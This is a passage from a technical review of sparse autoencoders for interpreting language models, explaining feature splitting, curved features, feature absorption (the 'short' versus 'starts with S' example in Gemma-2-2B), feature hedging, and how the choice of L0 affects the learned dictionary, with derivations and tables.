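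Real SAEs cannot reach this limit. Till noted that a one-layer encoder would struggle to keep a latent inactive on inputs close to its own direction, so many neighbouring latents would activate together. Dorrell's result therefore shows what the objective favours, but not how close an SAE of practical size comes to it.

### Features that are curves

The best-known candidates for curved features are the days of the week. Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of SAEs by the similarity of their decoder directions, then reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the reconstructions from one group formed a circle with the seven days in order, and those from another formed a similar circle for the months. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that the models use these circles to compute, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

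A circle lies in a plane, so a few latents could describe every point on it, but most points would then need two of them at once. The sparsity penalty favours more latents that each cover a short arc. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly until the SAE had dozens of latents.

They then worked out what this could do to an SAE's other features. Suppose that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that $n$ latents reduce the loss on each feature in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in step with the width $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number grows only as

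$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, doubling the width adds only about 62% more features, because the remaining latents split common features more finely. Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. In a simulation with one such feature, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. As the previous section explained, the effect largely disappeared in their toy experiments when the feature's strength varied.

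They looked for signs of the problem in Gemma Scope, reasoning that latents crowded onto one curve should have neighbours with almost the same direction. Few latents did. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined closely, those neighbours never fired.

But this check could miss many cases. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and studied features such as years, colours, temperatures and days. Latents that covered the same curve often did not have similar directions. Which latents fired together, or tended not to, was a better guide to which ones belonged to the same feature.

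Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In "capture", a small fixed group of latents describes the whole curve. In "shattering", almost separate sets of latents cover different parts of it. In "dilution", many overlapping latents share the curve and no small group accounts for it. SAEs trained on synthetic data with 48 known shapes showed all three, depending on how many latents could be active, and capture was best when about four could be. The SAEs trained on Llama mostly showed dilution and needed far more latents than the curve had dimensions. When the curve represented calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents that fired on years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade.

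These results show that SAEs spread a curved set of activations over many latents, but not that the points between the named values represent anything in the model. For the days of the week, those points seem not to. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gradually moved the activation for a day around the circle at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. The change was smoother when they intervened close to the output, where earlier work had found smooth behaviour.

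Engels and colleagues suggested that the gaps might represent time of day, since phrases such as "early morning" shifted a day towards the one before. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts, but clock times shifted a day by at most about 6 degrees, and "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" did not fill the gaps either. They moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, but it stayed close to one day's direction.

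Seven directions with varying strengths are much like seven ordinary features that happen to lie in a circle. On that view, an SAE that split a "day of the week" latent into seven would have found finer real features, as Bricken and colleagues supposed. But days are already a discrete concept, and Gupta and colleagues left continuous ones such as colour for future work.

Features can still split when each unit of the dictionary has several dimensions. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tested such units, called blocks, on synthetic curves. Features split, almost always into exactly two blocks, with dictionaries of 128, 256 and 512 blocks. The two blocks described nearly perpendicular components of the curve rather than different stretches of it, so this kind of splitting needs another explanation.

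### A yes-or-no property in ten pieces

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found that SAEs can split even a property with only two values. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". One property the model uses for this is whether the name it needs came first or second. SAEs trained on activations from this task regularly used ten or more latents for that property. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences with the same name order, and the sets mostly did not overlap or have any clear meaning.

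Randomness in training does not fully explain this, because SAEs with different random starting points or training data found similar pieces more often than chance would predict. Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with points drawn from two round clouds, one for each value of a property. An SAE with enough randomly placed latents had a lower loss than an ideal SAE with one latent per cloud, regardless of the L1 penalty's strength or the amount of data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a toy distribution on which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents outperforms the best dictionary of two.

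One latent can reconstruct only points along a single line, so it leaves a cloud's spread around that line as error. More latents can reconstruct more of the cloud. This is the third explanation with a region in place of a curve, and here splitting clearly improves the objective. Makelov and colleagues avoided calling the split a failure, since a two-valued property may not belong to the sparsest description of the activations. But a reader of the dictionary could not use the pieces as finer concepts.

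### When the general concept is lost

The two latents for L do little harm, because they are easy to find and together cover the letter. Some tasks may even require separating capitals from lower-case letters. The three base64 latents are more useful than the one they replaced, because they revealed a distinction the researchers had not thought to look for.

Splitting does more damage when the resulting latents are numerous or hard to identify. To switch off a general concept, a researcher has to find every latent that carries part of it, because any left on will still supply that part. Makelov and colleagues could use their SAEs to change the name order in GPT-2's activations, but they had to edit more latents than they did with a dictionary built from labelled examples.

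A commenter on Till's post argued that too much splitting is better than too little, because researchers can trace how a model works even if some features are split. Till replied that rare features might still be missing entirely. Concepts lost to splitting may be recoverable. Researchers have broken specific latents such as "Einstein" into more general ones, and work from 2026 found that general features lost at one width can return at a larger one.

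Chanin and colleagues were more concerned about general latents that remain and appear to work but have gaps than about missing ones, which are easier to notice. One of their latents fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which had a latent of its own.

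## "Starts with S" and "short": a general feature absorbed by a specific one

The latent that fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short" is an example of feature absorption, a term that Chanin and colleagues introduced. Absorption involves a parent feature, here "starts with S", and a child feature, here "short", which never occurs without the parent. An SAE with a latent for each would have to activate both on "short". If the S direction is added to the decoder column of the "short" latent, the SAE can activate only that latent and still produce the same reconstruction. The "starts with S" latent then has an exception that nobody could guess from the words it fires on.

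### Why absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues prove this for a simple case. The parent has direction $f_1$ and the child $f_2$. The two directions are at right angles, have length one, and always have strength 1 when present. An input contains both features with probability $p_{11}$, the parent alone with probability $p_{10}$, or neither. The proof considers a family of SAEs with two latents, in which a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of absorption. Their encoder directions $e$ and decoder columns $d$ are

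$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \qquad e_2 = f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1, \qquad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

When the parent occurs alone, the first latent has an activation of 1 and the second is silent, so the decoder returns $f_1$. When both features occur, the first latent's activation is $1-\delta$ and the second's is 1. The decoder then returns

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

Reconstruction is therefore perfect for every δ. The average sum of the activations, which the L1 penalty multiplies by λ, is

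$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

This falls steadily from $2p_{11} + p_{10}$ without absorption to $p_{11} + p_{10}$ with full absorption. If 5% of inputs contain both features and 20% contain only the parent, it falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

Part of that reduction comes from the loophole in the L1 penalty described in the first section. The column $d_2$ has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, so full absorption makes it 41% longer. Fixing every decoder column at length one closes the loophole. The child latent's activation then rises to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the L1 penalty for an input with both features becomes $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This penalty still keeps falling as δ rises from 0 to 1, but only from 2 to 1.41.

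| δ | Cost with both features, columns as in the proof | Average cost | Cost with both features, columns of length one | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.300 | 2.00 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.275 | 1.62 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 1.41 | 0.271 |

The saving of 0.59 per input is the same as for a "red triangle" latent, but no rare feature is dropped from the dictionary. The SAE keeps two latents for two features and reconstructs the inputs without error, so any positive λ, however small, favours absorption.

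The proof considers only this one path of solutions, so it shows that full absorption beats no absorption, but not that it beats every other arrangement. Chanin and colleagues state their conclusion on the assumption that the SAE learns weights of this form. For inputs that contain only these two features, a short argument shows that no dictionary can do better than full absorption. When columns have length one, the triangle inequality implies that the activations that reconstruct an input exactly must add up to at least the input's length. The two kinds of input have lengths 1 and √2, and the activations under full absorption add up to exactly these values. The argument fails if the strengths vary or other features are present. It also doesn't show that training reaches the predicted optimum, and some SAEs trained on synthetic data never do.

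We also cannot tell from this example's activations that the parent is present whenever the child is. Two features that never occur together, one along $f_1$ in 20% of inputs and one along $f_1 + f_2$ in 5%, would produce exactly the same data, and the fully absorbed dictionary would be correct for them. We can call that dictionary a mistake only if the parent's and child's strengths vary separately, or if we have evidence that the model uses the parent direction when the child is present.

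### The same thing in trained SAEs

Chanin and colleagues checked the prediction with the four-feature data on which an SAE had recovered every independent feature. The only change was that the second feature (the child), still present in 5% of inputs, now occurred only together with the first (the parent), which was present in 25%. With the same very weak penalty, the SAE still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly. The parent latent's decoder column also matched the parent exactly, but the latent did not activate when the child was present, and the child latent's column pointed along the sum of the two features. By the measures in the first section, the SAE recovered the parent's direction perfectly, but the parent latent missed a fifth of the parent's occurrences.

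If feature strengths are fixed, one latent can always add the right amount of the parent. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary around 1, the SAE learned partial absorption. On an input with both features at strength 1, the child latent's activation was 1.27 and the parent latent's was 0.22, almost exactly the values that the formulas with unit-length columns give for δ = 0.78. The child latent supplies 0.78 of the parent and the parent latent supplies the rest. At a parent strength of 0.9, the parent latent's activation fell to 0.12. At 0.75 it was zero, and the reconstruction contained slightly too much of the parent.

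They also let the child feature appear without the parent 5% of the time. Absorption then makes reconstruction worse on those inputs, because the child latent adds some of the parent feature when it is absent. The SAE still absorbed the parent feature, but less than before. When both features were present, the parent latent's activation was 0.67 instead of 1, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.33.

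A third run used BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty. Of the 12 features, the parent was present in 40% of inputs, the child in 60% of those, and each of the other ten in 15% of all inputs. With an average of two active latents per input, the SAE clearly absorbed the parent. Chanin and colleagues conclude that absorption lets such an SAE reconstruct more with the same number of latents. The frequencies suggest that the absorption depended on their choice of two latents. An average input contains 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.24 = 2.14 features, so a dictionary of the true features could not have covered them all with two. Absorption lowers the number needed to 1.9. With an average of 2.14 or more active latents, the true dictionary and the absorbed one could both have reconstructed everything, and their losses would have been equal.

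As with combination latents, forcing the encoder to use the decoder's directions fixes the simple case, but *Broken Latents* reports that the fix did not transfer cleanly to a language model.

### When the child is stronger than the parent

If an input contains the parent with strength $a$ and the child with strength $b$, the parent latent's reading is $a - \delta b$. ReLU sets negative readings to zero, so reconstruction is exact only if $a \ge \delta b$. Full absorption ($\delta = 1$) therefore requires the parent to be at least as strong as the child on every input where both occur. Peng and colleagues point out this condition, and their own theory does not assume it.

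If a child can be far stronger than its parent, only the opposite rearrangement stays exact. Instead of moving some of the parent into the child latent, it moves some of the child latent's work to the parent latent:

$$a f_1 + b f_2 = (a + \mu b)f_1 + b(f_2 - \mu f_1), \qquad \mu \ge 0$$

The child latent now points in a slightly wrong direction, but each latent fires on exactly the inputs that contain its feature. Peng and colleagues use this to prove that a large enough dictionary can have parent and child latents that fire on the right inputs, at least in the most common families. Their theorem assumes that the researcher allows the right number of active latents, that only one child of a family is present at a time, and that the strengths of parent and child range widely over their possible combinations. It applies to reconstruction under a fixed limit on active latents, so it does not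 cover the L1 penalty. In the toy run with a varying parent, that penalty was enough for training to lower the activations even though this introduced a small error.

The condition also protects less than it may seem to, because a weak parent can be absorbed with a small δ. If the parent always has 0.12 times the child's strength, a child latent with δ = 0.12 supplies the parent's whole contribution, and the parent latent can stay inactive. With unit-length columns, the sparsity penalty per unit of child strength falls from 1.12 to 1.007, which removes almost all of the parent latent's share. Absorption depends on a steady ratio between the two strengths, which a latent for one particular word may well have, since the word is spelled the same way each time.

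"Absorption" has also acquired a different meaning. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, ask when one latent for "fruit" is cheaper than separate latents for "apple", "banana" and "pear". Each child in their model is the parent direction plus a part of its own, of length α. When $k$ children are present, separate latents cost λk and make no error, while the fruit latent costs only λ but leaves an error of α²k. The single latent wins when

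$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With two children present and α = 0.5, that means λ must be at least 0.5. Here the general latent survives and the specific ones disappear, the reverse of the "short" case. The child latents already contain the parent direction, so they are the absorbing latents in Chanin and colleagues' terms. The two results are different failures, and the formula does not predict when a "starts with S" latent will have gaps.

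### "Short" in Gemma 2

To look for absorption in the language model Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues needed a parent feature whose presence they could check for any word, so they used the word's first letter. Each prompt gave examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained one linear probe per letter on the activations at that new word, using 80% of the words for training and the rest for testing. They then looked in the Gemma Scope SAEs for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe.

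Most letters had one or two latents that were obvious candidates, but the letter latents did worse than the probes on average in every SAE. In SAEs with a low L0, they were seldom wrong when they fired but missed many words that began with their letter. In SAEs with a high L0, they fired on most of those words but also on many others.

The "short" example comes from an SAE at layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 detected words beginning with S with an F1 of 0.81. That latent did not activate on "short", although the S probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which fires on variants such as "short" and "SHORT", was active instead. Its decoder column had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other words, so it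 added about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 does on those words.

The researchers then tested whether the model used that contribution. They set one latent at a time to zero at the word "short", leaving the SAE's reconstruction error in place, and measured how far the model's score for S fell relative to the average score of the other 25 letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered it by more than 6 points, while removing any other latent had an effect of less than 0.5. When they repeated the test after taking the probe direction out of latent 1085, its effect almost vanished, which shows that the latent affected the score for S almost entirely through that direction.

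This supplies the evidence that the two-feature proof lacked. The activations alone could equally come from separate features for "short" and for all other words starting with S. But the model read the first letter of "short" from the same direction it uses for other words, so the parent feature was present and in use on this input even though its own latent did not activate. The small cosine is also consistent with a weak parent with a steady ratio. If the probe approximates the feature's direction well, the S component was only about an eighth as large as everything else in the "short" latent's decoder column.

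Absorption can interfere with control as well as detection. In a separate experiment, Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and switched on the latent for another. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, this shifted the model's prediction substantially on average, but the prediction changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because switching off the main latent does nothing when another latent represents the word's first letter. However, the experiment did not establish that absorption caused the failures.

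### Counting absorbed words

One word in one SAE could be a curiosity, so Chanin and colleagues turned the case into a measure. For each letter, they first find the main latents with the k-sparse probes described in the previous section, which allows for letters that have split into, say, capitals and lower case. They collect the test words on which all the main latents are silent but the linear probe is right. For these words, up to 200 per letter, they estimate the effect of removing each active latent. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent by at least 1.0. The rate for a letter is

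$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words of that letter that the probe classifies correctly}}$$

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0, with no clear pattern across layers. To check that absorption was not specific to one model or type of SAE, they trained their own SAEs on the early layers of two other models. They found it in L1 SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B and in both L1 and TopK SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B.

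The measure stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B because, at around layer 18, the model copies the first letter from the word's position to the position where it will write its answer. After that, removing a latent at the word's position has little effect, even if it absorbed the letter. Chanin and colleagues expect absorption to continue in later layers but could not test it this way.

They suggest replacing the removal test with a calculation of how much each latent contributes to the probe direction. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, uses this approach, and *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) reports that it gives more consistent results across layers. Unlike the removal test, however, the calculation doesn't prove that the model relies on the latent.

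Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, applied this version of the measure to 36 SAEs at layer 12 of the same model. TopK autoencoders with about 65,000 latents absorbed 22% to 32% of a letter's words when 20 to 40 latents were active. With 160 or more active, no TopK autoencoder exceeded 2.4%. ReLU autoencoders never exceeded 7.8%, which is surprising if the L1 penalty is the main cause of absorption. These results make more sense if a typical word has far more than 40 active features, though nobody knows how many it has. Absorption would then free one of the limited places for another latent, as in the BatchTopK toy run.

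The TopK results also show how the parent latent fails to fire. With 20 active latents, its value before the cutoff was still positive on 85% to 96% of the words where only a more specific latent fired, compared with 2% to 12% for a randomly chosen latent. The parent responded weakly to the letter but did not rank in the top 20. With 80 or more active latents, it fell far below the cutoff, with a median rank between 500 and 2,900.

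### How far to trust the rates

Chanin and colleagues chose all three thresholds by inspecting examples, so the exact rate of 22% means little by itself. They report that a wide range of values would have worked as well, such as a lead of 0.5 to 3.0 over the next latent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues provide better evidence with a count that avoids most of the thresholds. They measured how often a specific latent fired on a word starting with the letter while no main latent did. Across the TopK autoencoders, this share had a correlation of 0.975 with the absorption rate. Comparisons between SAEs therefore hardly depend on the thresholds, even if the absorption rate itself does.

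The original measure probably also counts too few cases. It requires the main latents to be completely inactive and a single other latent to dominate, so it misses words where several latents share the parent direction. It also misses partial absorption, in which the main latent still fires weakly and other latents supply the rest of the parent direction. The toy runs produced partial absorption as soon as strengths varied, and *SAEBench* reports that it is common in real SAEs.

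Absorption does not explain every missed word. In ReLU autoencoders with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9% to 70% of a letter's words, but no other latent carried the letter on the words they missed. Those SAEs had no proper latent for the letter. The main latents also missed many Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-" and "me-", including 327 that the probe classified correctly, but only seven of these were absorbed. Zhang, Lin and colleagues attribute the rest to the language model's weak signal for the first letter. When they used the most specific latent that covered most of a letter's words as the letter's detector, absorption explained only 19% of the misses.

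A harder objection is that spelling is an unusual task, and other hierarchies could behave differently. A language model seldom needs the first letter of a word, so the first-letter feature may be weak compared with the word's meaning. A word also completely determines its first letter, which makes every word a potential child of a first-letter feature.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to ten families of concepts in GPT-2, each with 4 to 16 members. A probe detects whether a word belongs to the family, and the test checks whether the family's main latents fire on every member. In TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders with 24,576 latents, the main latents did not fire at all and another latent carried the family direction in 21% to 30% of cases, compared with 15% to 28% for first letters. Absorption therefore also occurs outside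 spelling, although the results for families varied a good deal between training runs, and nobody removed latents to check that GPT-2 used those directions.

The claim that sparser SAEs absorb more has good support in Gemma 2 but less elsewhere, and the GPT-2 results do not reproduce the trend. As L0 rose from 60 to 240, a measure that includes partial absorption of first letters rose from 12% to 23% in TopK autoencoders and from 9% to 32% in BatchTopK ones. Complete absorption fell slightly in TopK autoencoders and rose in BatchTopK ones. With more latents active, more of them can contribute a little of the letter's direction, which may explain the rise in the partial measure but not the rise in complete absorption.

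### Is the specific feature really a child?

In the proof, the child never occurs without the parent. "Short" fits that description, but many absorbing latents do not. Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied a TopK autoencoder with about 4,000 latents in which latent 3477 stood for the letter S. It missed 682 of the test words beginning with S. Other latents had absorbed 486 of them, and latent 2108 alone accounted for 306. Latent 2108 stood for the letters "st" anywhere in a word. It fired on words such as "stasis", but 44% of the words it fired on, including "isStatic" and "RestController", did not begin with S.

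The pattern held across 31 SAEs, where about half of the words that activated a typical absorbing latent began with some other letter. Many of these latents stood for a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "zuhause", which do not all start with the same letter. Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other, and that the SAE uses the more specific concept where they overlap.

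They also report that none of the 7,067 absorbing latents fired mainly on inputs where the parent latent fired too. This is weaker evidence against a strict hierarchy than it sounds, because absorption means that the parent latent doesn't fire where the absorbing latent does. Even a perfect child such as "short" would fail that test. The better evidence is that absorbing latents also fire on words that don't start with the letter. This is compatible with the explanation based on sparsity, since the toy SAE also absorbed a parent that was present only 95% of the time when the child was. But overlaps of about half are far lower than any in the toy runs, and the proof does not cover them.

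"Starts with S" may not be quite the right parent either. The latents that covered most of a letter's words also tended to fire on words with that letter in second place. The latent for B, for example, fired on "getBean" and "listBox". Only 5% of these latents matched their letter closely. The variable in the model, or at least the one the SAEs found, may be closer to "has this letter near the start". Some apparent errors would then come from the researchers' label, but the label would not explain why the S latent does not fire on "short", which begins with S.

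The number of absorbing latents matters more than their exact meaning to anyone who wants a complete detector. In the TopK autoencoder with 65,000 latents and 40 active, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and it took 26 of them to cover half of the absorbed words. A researcher who found a letter's main latent would have no obvious way to find the absorbing ones without labelled examples.

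### Do the general latents come back?

Chanin and colleagues doubted that changing the width or sparsity would be enough to solve the problem. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained TopK autoencoders on text embeddings, which represent a whole passage with one vector, and tracked a latent for the prefix "a" across SAEs of increasing width. With 512 latents, the "a" latent fired on 88% to 100% of examples for each of four longer prefixes, "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048, it still fired on every "ah" example but on only 24% to 39% of examples for the other three, which now had their own latents. With 131,072, it again fired on 93% to 100% of examples for each longer prefix, and all four prefixes also had their own latents.

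In the middle-sized SAE, the decoder columns for "ab", "ap" and "as" each contained some of the general "a" direction, as the theory of absorption predicts. Peng and colleagues measured this with the latents of the widest SAE as stand-ins for the true features, so they could not have found such mixing in the widest SAE itself. They measured the return of the general latent with labelled examples, so that result does not depend on the stand-ins. They also tested hierarchies of places and species, and on average the two widest SAEs had the best detection at every level.

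These SAEs differed in both width and the number of latents they could activate at once. The limit was 32 for the SAE with 2,048 latents and 128 for the widest. When Peng and colleagues set the limit to 128 for the narrower SAEs too, the general "a" latent no longer disappeared. They suggest that it had disappeared mainly because the limit was too tight, which agrees with the arithmetic of the BatchTopK toy run.

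Loosening the limit has its own cost, however. Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared TopK autoencoders with about 65,000 latents at three levels of L0, with these averages over the 26 letters:

| L0 | Words of the letter on which only a more specific latent fires | Share of the main latent's words that begin with the letter | F1 of the main latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35% | 80% | 0.39 |
| 160 | 4% | 42% | 0.55 |
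| 640 | 0% | 16% | 0.19 |

At an L0 of 160, absorption had almost disappeared, but more than half of the words that activated a letter's main latent began with a different letter. At an L0 of 640, there was no measurable absorption, and the main latent for a typical letter fired on at least half of the words beginning with each of about nine letters.

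## Too few latents or the wrong sparsity: correlated features mixed together

Letting more latents fire removed absorption from the first-letter latents but left them firing on the wrong letters. Sparsity therefore seems to have a right value, and so does width. If too few latents fire, or the dictionary has too few of them, a latent can lower the reconstruction error by mixing parts of other features into its own. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) described how, when the dictionary is too narrow, a latent that represents one feature also takes on part of any correlated feature that has no latent of its own. They call this feature hedging.

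### One latent, two features

Their simplest example has two features at right angles, each with strength 1, and an SAE with a single latent. Feature 1 appears alone in 20% of inputs and together with feature 2 in another 5%. Feature 2 never appears without feature 1. Ideally, the latent would point along feature 1 and ignore feature 2.

Suppose instead that the latent points along $f_1 + t f_2$, scaled to length one, and that the encoder uses the same direction. The squared error is $t^2/(1+t^2)$ when feature 1 is alone and $(1-t)^2/(1+t^2)$ when both are present. On average it is

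$$\frac{0.20\,t^2 + 0.05\,(1-t)^2}{1+t^2}$$

With $t = 0$ the latent is correct, and the average error of 0.05 comes entirely from inputs where feature 2 is missing from the reconstruction. A small tilt reduces that error in proportion to $t$, while the error it adds on the other inputs grows only with $t^2$, so some tilt always helps, however rarely feature 2 occurs. The best value is $t = 0.24$, which lowers the average error to 0.038. When Chanin and colleagues trained such an SAE, its latent contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1.

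This latent still fires on exactly the inputs that contain feature 1, so it would work as a detector. But its direction is wrong, so a researcher who used it to add feature 1 to a model's activations would also add some of feature 2.

If feature 2 can also occur alone, the decoder's offset matters. The offset is part of every reconstruction, so it can supply the average amount of feature 2 found in inputs without feature 1. The latent then only has to supply the difference. If it fires with an activation of 1 whenever feature 1 is present, the decoder column with the lowest squared error is

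$$d = f_1 + \big[P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)\big]\, f_2$$

The bracket is zero for independent features and negative for features that tend to avoid each other. The trained SAEs followed the same pattern:

| Feature 2 present when feature 1 is | Feature 2 present when feature 1 is not | Difference | Feature 2 in the trained latent | Does a stronger L1 penalty help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
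| 20% | 20% | 0 | None | Not needed |
| 20% | 0% | +0.2 | Positive share | No |
| 20% | 10% | +0.1 | Positive share | Yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
| 10% | 20% | −0.1 | Negative share | No |

The L1 penalty helps only when the latent includes a positive share of feature 2 and some inputs contain feature 2 alone. The latent fires weakly on those inputs, which raises the penalty. A strict hierarchy has no such inputs, and a negative share never makes the latent fire more often.

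With a second latent, the SAE perfectly recovered both features in each of the two correlated pairs in the last two rows, even when the penalty was weak.

### The opposite of absorption

For the strict hierarchy, adding a second latent replaces hedging with absorption. The sparsity term of the loss causes absorption, which can leave the reconstruction perfect, while the squared error causes hedging even without a sparsity penalty. Absorption makes the parent latent miss some inputs but can leave its direction unchanged, whereas hedging changes both the encoder and decoder directions. Widening an SAE reduces hedging but allows more absorption, so narrowing it to avoid absorption increases hedging. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest narrow SAEs inside wider ones, face the same trade-off.

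Forcing the encoder to use the decoder's directions, which removed absorption in simple cases, does not remove hedging. *Broken Latents* tested an SAE of this kind with only five latents on data with 20 features. When the features were independent, the SAE perfectly learned the five that mattered most for reconstruction. The researchers then made one of the unlearned features the parent of two learned ones. The latents for both children mixed in part of the parent. Each also included a negative component of the other child, probably because the reconstruction would otherwise have contained too much of the parent when both children were present.

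### Adding latents to a trained SAE

Chanin and colleagues had to look for hedging in language models indirectly. If an existing latent contains part of a feature that has no latent, adding a latent for that feature should remove that part from the existing one. They trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained on another 250 million. They also trained a copy without the extra latents on the same text. For each original latent, they measured how much its decoder column differed between the two versions along the directions of the new latents, then subtracted the same measurement along 64 random directions. The average over all original latents is the "hedging degree", and a value above zero indicates more hedging than chance would produce.

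They measured the degree of hedging in SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. It was far higher at widths of 4,096 and below, but did not reach zero even in the widest SAEs. Changing L0 from about 5 to 200 had a much smaller effect. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than L1 SAEs, which fits the toy-model result that an L1 penalty can discourage positive shares.

In one case, the researchers added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192, and it learned to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. By this measure, latent 3094 lost the most in the new latent's direction. It fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for style sheet links but also for others. Before the addition, latent 3094 had apparently mixed the general attribute with some of its most common use.

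The trend with width is less convincing evidence that narrowness causes hedging than the toy experiments are. Adding 64 latents enlarges an SAE of 128 by half but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%, and that alone would probably make an average over all the old latents fall with width. Random directions are also a lenient comparison, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both the new latents and any accidental differences between the two versions are likely to lie along the high-variance directions.

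### Too few active latents

An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still be unable to use enough of them at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested this with five features, each present in 40% of inputs, so inputs contained two on average. One feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were not correlated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly.

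The researchers then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary. Training moved the SAE away from this dictionary, and the four latents for the other features each mixed in part of the shared feature. When the correlation was −0.4, they mixed in a negative component of it. Because the SAE started with the correct dictionary, poor optimisation cannot explain the result.

Negative shares could be common in language models, since most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter. Adding such a latent's direction to the activations would push the model towards a combination of features that may be meaningless. They suspect this contributes to the disappointing results of steering with SAEs.

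A larger test used 50 correlated features, with an average of 11 present at once, and SAEs with 50 latents. At an L0 of 11, the SAE again learned every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. This SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary, also limited to an L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88.

Features mix for the same reason as in the one-latent case. If an input contains two features but only one of their latents can fire, tilting that latent slightly towards the other feature lowers the average error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the true dictionary is then not a local minimum of the reconstruction error. But their proof leaves out the offset, and it implies that even independent features will mix. Their experiment with uncorrelated features showed no mixing, presumably because the offset can supply the average amount of the missing feature.

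### Too many active latents

Setting L0 too high also damages the dictionary, but in a different way. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a toy dataset with 20 features, about five of them active at once. At an L0 of 4, which is too low, the loss favours a wrong dictionary, and the SAE mixed the most widely correlated feature into all the other latents. At 6, some latents were slightly wrong, but without that systematic pattern, and at 8 most were badly wrong. This is probably because the spare active latents let many different dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, so the loss no longer favours the true one.

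An experiment with the 50-feature data supports this distinction. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training with an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to the correct value of 11, the SAE still learned the true features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong. Starting with too many active latents is therefore safer than starting with too few.

### Looking for the right L0

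For language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating the right L0 from the angles between decoder columns. If many latents contain part of the same feature, their directions become more alike. For example, two latents for perpendicular features have a cosine similarity of 0.09 instead of 0 if each latent also contains 0.3 of a third feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train SAEs at a range of L0 values, average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents in each SAE, and look for the L0 with the lowest average. In the 50-feature toy data, the average was lowest at the true L0 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders.

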